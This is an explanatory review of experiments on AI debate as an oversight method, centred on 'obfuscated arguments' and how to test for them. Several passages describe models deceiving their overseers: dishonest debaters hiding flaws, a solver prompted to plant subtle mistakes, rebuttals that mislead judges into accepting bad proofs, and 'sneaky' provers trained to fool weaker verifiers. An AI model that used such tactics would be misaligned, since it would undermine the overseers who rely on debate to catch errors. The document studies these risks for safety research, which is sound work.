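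Judges often followed the critic's mistakes. In programming debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, the judge's recall, which is roughly the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think this is probably "rubber stamping". They note that the judge and critic come from the same family of models and may share blind spots. Question difficulty may also explain part of the difference, since critics are more often wrong on harder questions.

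Elasky and colleagues write that the obfuscated arguments concern "does not directly apply" to their protocol, because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal with particular differences in computing power. This reason is weak, because Barnes and Christiano's 2020 definition doesn't mention the number of rebuttals, and they built their examples for debates with many rounds. A better reason to think the concern doesn't directly apply is that the critics had no incentive to oppose the solver. A commenter on the later account objected that this is a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate. The authors accepted that their game was collaborative and said they planned to test the adversarial kind.

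The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. The reply included ordinary accuracy for each combination. Debate improved on consultancy by about 11 percentage points on both logic tasks and by 7.6 on programming with the larger Qwen models, but by only 2.5 on mathematics with the same models.

### Flaws that critics suspected but could not show

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, looked at how critics win and lose on individual problems. It used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong, taken from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical theorems to be proved in Lean, a formal language). For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker open model scored the results. The researchers could then imitate training by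 picking the highest-scoring statements.

On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge liked best made the solver win more often but become less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this, and picking the most effective critiques added almost nothing on average. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles, but on Lean proofs it lowered accuracy while helping the solver win more often. This looks like judge hacking, with the solver's defence misleading the judge into accepting more bad proofs.

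Critics usually succeeded on the programming problems when they could work out a *counterexample*, an input on which the program gives the wrong answer. One program, written for a problem about a random walk on a star-shaped network, used a formula the solver had guessed from a single example. For the smallest network with two arms, the formula gives an average of 6 steps to visit every point. In a weaker critique, the critic also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula was right by accident. In a stronger one, the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, which completely convinced the judge.

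The true figure is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the end of one arm and, on average, four more to reach the other. The formula is wrong, and the input used in the stronger critique proves it, but the critique's own calculation was wrong too. The judge's correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the critic understood the error.

On another problem, even the strongest critiques failed to produce a counterexample. The program had to find the cheapest combination of two kinds of machine that reaches a target capacity. It searched as if the cost fell to a single lowest point and then rose. The critic wrote that the cost might not follow this pattern, tried two sets of numbers on which the program worked, and concluded that a more complicated case could go wrong.

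It was right, as a simple case shows. Suppose a large machine makes 10 units and costs 10, a small machine makes 3 units and costs 1, and the target is 9. Three small machines meet the target for 3. The program compares using one small machine with using two, adding a large machine each time to meet the target, and gets costs of 11 and 12. Because two small machines cost more than one, it rules out using more, never tries three, and reports 10.

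This is the closest example in the four studies to a debater who knows that an argument is wrong but can't show where. It still differs from an obfuscated argument, because the critic had named the faulty part of the program, and anyone running the program on small inputs would soon have found a failure. The prompt also forbade critics to concede, so the critic would have claimed a flaw even in a correct program, and we can't tell from its claim what it believed.

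The critics in this experiment also had no private space to think. They sometimes listed several supposed flaws, realised as they wrote that these weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. Arcadia Alignment notes that by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether critics have more knowledge than they can convey. They held the solver fixed and trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do this reasonably well on unseen problems, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly.

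Obfuscated arguments would produce this gap, since a critic may recognise a wrong solution without knowing which step is wrong. But a judge that rarely changes its verdict, or whose verdicts vary at random, would also produce it, and Kenton and colleagues consider these causes more likely. They did not analyse this experiment's transcripts in detail, so it is unclear whether the critic could have named the wrong step.

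One of their prompts covers this situation. It tells a critic that can't find an error not to call the solution correct, because mistakes are hard to isolate, and to direct the judge to the part that most needs checking. The paper doesn't report how often critics did this, or how often the part they chose contained the mistake.

### Attacking one written solution

Critics in these games have an easier task than the honest debaters of 2020. The solver writes the whole solution before the critic responds, so the critic can see every step. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the critic could also reason privately at any length and, in the simplest version, speak last. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that seeing the solution first gives the critic a clear advantage, because the solver has to write a solution that withstands any objection the critic chooses.

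In a debate with recursion, the honest debater has to choose a branch of an argument tree that is mostly unwritten. When a solution is finished, a critic can check every step, even if there are 40, for example. The critic can also solve the problem independently and tell the judge that the answer is different, without finding the mistake. These results therefore support making debaters write their arguments out in full, as doubly-efficient debate requires, but they provide little evidence about arguments too long to write out. Arcadia Alignment says it wants to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler claims, but its first experiments didn't include any.

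The rules of the 2026 games also made finding a mistake less useful. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the judge decided whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. A solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer, so after the critic points out a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem to know whether the flaw matters. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than checking one step and removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

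Kenton and colleagues also tested a solver that was prompted to work out the right answer privately and then hide a subtle mistake that led to a different one. At first its solutions contained unexplained leaps and conclusions that didn't follow from its own work, and it sometimes gave away its intention. Even a solution with a well-hidden mistake would not have been obfuscated in the 2020 sense, because the solver would have known where the mistake was. During training, the solver stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers suggest that answering correctly was the easier way to win, which may not be true of problems that the solver can't solve.

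## Has anyone tested language models for obfuscated arguments directly?

No published experiment up to October 2026 seems to have had a language model build obfuscated arguments and then measured whether an equally able opponent could find the flaw. Suitable questions for such a test may not exist yet. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AISI, calls for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed with obfuscated arguments.

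The closest attempt at a direct test is a trial of prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which one debater splits a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each part. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play both roles. The training failed before obfuscated arguments could become a problem.

### A trial of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories that most earlier debate experiments used. Each debate began with the claim that one of the answers was correct. When a debate reached its last subclaim, they had a stronger model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) check it several times and took the majority verdict.

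Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, and Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds. After every round, they adjusted the estimator to lower its *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability it states and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only every fifth round, at most about 20 times.

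Neither debater learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou concluded that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds.

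A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows basic failures. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator answered close to 50% at every level. In the theory, 50% is a sensible answer when nobody can tell which half of an argument is false, but here the estimator had the whole story, which could have settled the matter, and failed to use it.

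The failure was in optimisation, so the trial provides almost no evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou acknowledge this. They built no benchmark of arguments with hidden flaws, didn't measure obfuscation, and kept the trees shallow to save computation, which ruled out the long chains of dependent subclaims where the problem should appear. They also don't think the result refutes the protocol.

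Their explanation of the failure is more doubtful. They attribute it to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn by gradual adjustment, rather than to scale. But they also list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. Trying three sizes can't rule out scale when all three are small and the prover gets only a couple of dozen updates. Their abstract also says that agents came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that hardly changed.

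The training also departed from the original protocol, in which the estimator loses whatever the prover gains and nobody has to know whether each subclaim is true. Guan and Hou had the stronger model label the subclaims and trained the estimator directly on those labels. They describe two comparison methods, a model answering alone and a debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack. They report no results for either, so it is unclear whether the older rules would have failed in the same way.

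When they announced the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving warned that implementing it exactly as written might be too restrictive for a working training algorithm. They suggested that experimenters keep its main features and adapt the rest. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of the same agenda, proposes a trial with people in both roles. People can split a claim about a story into sensible parts, so a human trial could show whether the rules work before anyone solves the training problem. No one appears to have published such a trial.

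Guan and Hou propose that future work start with subclaims that a program can check. Researchers would then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, let both debaters learn, and only then try deep trees with hidden flaws. That order makes sense for developing a training method, but researchers don't need a working version of prover-estimator debate to find out whether a model can build an obfuscated argument.

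### Experiments that cover part of the question

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write convincing wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems, though without an opponent. They rewarded a "helpful" prover when a smaller model, the verifier, accepted its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover when the verifier accepted its wrong ones. They also kept retraining the verifier to tell the two apart. They wanted to make correct solutions easier for a weaker reader to check.

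Like a dishonest debater, the sneaky prover tries to make a wrong answer convincing. But the experiment measured whether it fooled a weaker verifier, while an obfuscated argument has to defeat an opponent as able as the debater who wrote it. Solutions to grade-school math problems are short enough for such an opponent to check in full. The method also relied on known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues ended by asking for versions that need few or no known answers.

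Earlier work found a tension between getting answers right and writing solutions that others can check. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), divides the work between a solver trained only to be correct and a translator that rewrites its solution in checkable form. The translator can succeed only if a checkable version exists. Nobody knows how often one exists for long arguments that rest on a model's intuition.

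Another small experiment, from 2026, tested debates in which the judge could check only a few facts, as the judge in a recursive debate can check only a few leaves. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented countries three times. The debaters could read a page-long description of the country. The judge couldn't, but could ask another model whether a particular assertion matched it.

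| Checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

A few checks made both judges worse. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, though this was tested in only 39 debates. When the smaller judge was wrong after checking, it had usually confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and taken it as support for the conclusion. When the larger judge was wrong, the checking model had more often rejected a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater.

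A judge who treats confirmed statements this way would do badly against an obfuscated argument, in which nearly every statement is true. But the honest debater in this experiment had the description and could see what was wrong with the opponent's case. The dishonest debater was told only to argue convincingly, so the experiment tested how judges use facts, not whether an opponent can find a hidden flaw.

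### Could the earlier experiments have found the problem?

Irving thinks no one has. In a comment on the June 2025 announcement of prover-estimator debate, he wrote that later oversight experiments, whether or not they used debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that this had led to too little experimental work on the details. The UK institute hoped to arrange more debates with human participants and build datasets for probing obfuscated arguments.

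An underpowered experiment is too small to detect a real effect reliably. Irving wrote "in various ways", so he seems to have meant more than the number of debates, but he didn't name studies or give a calculation. His broader point fits the experiments from 2023 to 2025, most of which used stories in which an honest debater could look for a refutation. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, the account of the July 2026 training experiment with Qwen debaters, adds that most published work on debate with language models uses old, weak models.

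Barnes agreed that better experiments were needed. She wanted a high standard of success, such as whether the judge gets the right answer with very high reliability, and well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, rather than larger experiments. If researchers only ask whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, she wrote, they need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving had made the same point to Pfau a few weeks before, and he saw the high standard as a difference between Barnes's experiments and some of the later ones.

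Barnes also gave two reasons why the problem might rarely come up in practice, without claiming that either was true.

One is that obfuscated arguments may be hard to build for an arbitrary claim. She thought it "definitely plausible" that her 2020 recipe would fail, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. The recipe needs subclaims that are about 50% likely to be true, and debaters who know a subject well may know too much about its parts to find many of these. Someone could test this by asking a capable model to follow the recipe and counting how often it succeeds.

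The other is that for nearly anything the debaters know, there may be an honest argument that is compact and stable enough to win. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate without any paired examples, but said they might be relatively rare. She also wondered whether the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. If so, the problem would be less serious than the 2020 debates suggested.

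When a commenter asked for a claim that might have no stable argument, Barnes answered that stability and compactness trade off against each other. She thought the important thing was how quickly exploring the argument tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest, and an experiment can measure that directly.

Pfau considered the second reason a priority to study, and proposed questions he called "proof advice". A typical question would be whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a correct proof that uses a different technique, so checking the mathematics won't settle the dispute. The debaters would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau intended the questions as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next, and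 wrote that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this area.

These questions would show whether honest debaters can support things they know but can't easily prove to someone else, provided the rules stopped debaters from quoting the textbook. Otherwise the debate would become another contest over a hidden text. The questions would be less useful for testing whether a dishonest debater can conceal a flaw, since the dishonest side's proof may not contain one.

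### What a direct test needs

A test has to reproduce the conditions in Barnes and Christiano's definition, including that neither debater knows where the flaw is. The researchers do need to know where it is, so that they can tell whether the opponent found it.

Researchers could arrange this by multiplying two large primes and asking a debater to argue that the product is prime, as in the RSA-2048 example, except that the researchers would know the factors. This would be a useful check on the measuring method, because the opponent should do no better than chance. It wouldn't show much about ordinary subjects, where a debater has to invent subclaims that sound natural.

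A test using software would be closer to real work. Suppose a program gives the right output for every input up to a million except one. The researchers have run it on all of them and know which one fails. They tell both debaters that a failure exists, but neither may run the program. The dishonest debater has to argue that the program is correct, splitting the inputs into ranges or cases and defending each part. The honest debater has to say which part is false. If it understands the code, it may see at once which case the programmer overlooked. Otherwise it has to guess.

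The dishonest debater needs instructions to build this kind of argument, and preferably training that rewards it for leaving the opponent unable to find the flaw. Otherwise, failure might only mean that the model didn't find the strategy, or abandoned it because its developers had trained it to be honest. The opponent should be a copy of the same model with the same computing budget.

Before the debate, researchers should ask the opponent privately whether the conclusion is wrong. If the opponent can't tell, it may lose because it doesn't understand the subject, and the debate should be classified separately. Researchers should also ask a saved copy of the dishonest debater where the flaw is. If its guesses are much better than chance, the debater is concealing a mistake it can locate. Models are easy to copy, so the test could also include cross-examination to keep ambiguous wording from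 being mistaken for obfuscation.

A test needs an argument that is too long for either side to check, and researchers should measure this instead of assuming it. If an argument has 1,024 leaves and one is false, an opponent with time to check 50 would find the false one about 5% of the time by picking at random. It has to do better than that to show that it understands the argument.

Measuring the opponent's success rate at several depths would reveal more than measuring it at one. If the opponent is guessing one branch at a time, each extra level should halve its chance of reaching the flaw. If it understands the subject well enough to choose the right branch, its success rate should fall much more slowly. How quickly the rate falls would therefore measure the distinction Barnes wanted a protocol to detect.

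For comparison, a test also needs long false arguments with a flaw the opponent should spot, to confirm that the opponent is competent and trying. It needs long correct arguments too, to show how often the opponent claims to have found a mistake where there is none, and whether a judge can tell correct arguments from obfuscated ones.

Existing datasets of flawed reasoning do only part of this. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes several, covering medicine, science and mathematics, with errors that experts have marked or checked. It suggests adding errors that a model has learned to hide, since the present ones don't come from systems trained to evade detection. It also acknowledges that where an error lies can be ambiguous even to someone who has both the right answer and the flawed one. If a step doesn't follow from an earlier definition, an expert could reasonably mark the step or the definition.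 The software test avoids this ambiguity because the failing input belongs to exactly one range, but its arguments are much tidier than those people usually make about physics or research.

Frontier models had also reached or passed the estimated level of human experts on most of those datasets by the time of publication. The July 2026 researchers had similar difficulty finding questions whose answers were easy to score and that left room for a large open model to improve, because developers had already trained on many of the obvious candidates. The researchers asked readers to suggest others.

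### How many debates it would take

Suppose judges are right in 88% of ordinary debates, and obfuscated arguments lower this to 83%. Researchers compare the two conditions at the usual 5% significance level, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of debates needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

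where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.88 and 0.83, the part in square brackets is 0.2467 and the last part is 0.0025, so *n* is about 775, or 1,550 debates in all.

Earlier experiments were mostly smaller. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used 128 questions for each task in 2024. By the same formula, an experiment with 128 questions per condition has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 88% only if accuracy drops to about 75%. With the 433 questions that Arnesen and colleagues used, accuracy would have to drop to about 81%. Using the same questions in both conditions makes smaller drops somewhat easier to detect, but these experiments would probably still have been too small to detect a loss of two or three percentage points.

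Choosing better questions helps far more than adding debates. The five-point fall might come from a fifth of the questions, if accuracy fell from 88% to 63% on those and did not change on the rest. A test that used only those questions would need about 43 debates per condition. This is the practical reason to build the dataset that the UK institute has asked for.

Even a large enough comparison of accuracy would not show why accuracy fell, because judge hacking can lower it by the same amount. Asking the opponent where the flaw is avoids relying on the judge. Suppose each argument has 16 places where the flaw could be, and the opponent names one. An opponent guessing at random would be right three or more times in ten debates only about 2% of the time. One that can find the flaw half the time would do so about 95% of the time. Ten debates could therefore show that such an opponent does better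 than chance.

Showing that the opponent does no better than chance takes many debates, since a few failures could be bad luck. If it never finds the flaw in 59 debates, researchers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 5%.

| What researchers want to show | Debates needed |
|---|---|
| Judge accuracy falls from 88% to 83% on mixed questions | about 1,550 |
| Judge accuracy falls from 88% to 63% on suitable questions | about 86 |
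| The opponent beats a 1 in 16 chance, if it really succeeds half the time | about 10 |
| The opponent succeeds less than 5% of the time | 59, with no successes |

These numbers hold only if each debate is about a different question. Fifty-nine debates about the same program would mostly show how well a model understands that program.

Money is not the main obstacle to running debates between models. The July 2026 researchers estimated a cost of about $2.50 for 512 debates, including updates to the models, when the debaters had 30 billion parameters and wrote short statements. At that price, 1,550 debates would cost about $8, though a newer or larger model might cost ten times as much. Human judges, however, would need about 260 hours for 1,550 debates if they spent ten minutes on each, as the OpenAI team allowed in 2019.

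Barnes's preferred standard needs no comparison group. If judges' true accuracy is 97%, about 110 debates give roughly an 80% chance of showing that it is above 90%, the 2019 target. At ten minutes a debate, the judging would take less than 20 hours, which leaves time for the longer and more careful debates she wanted.
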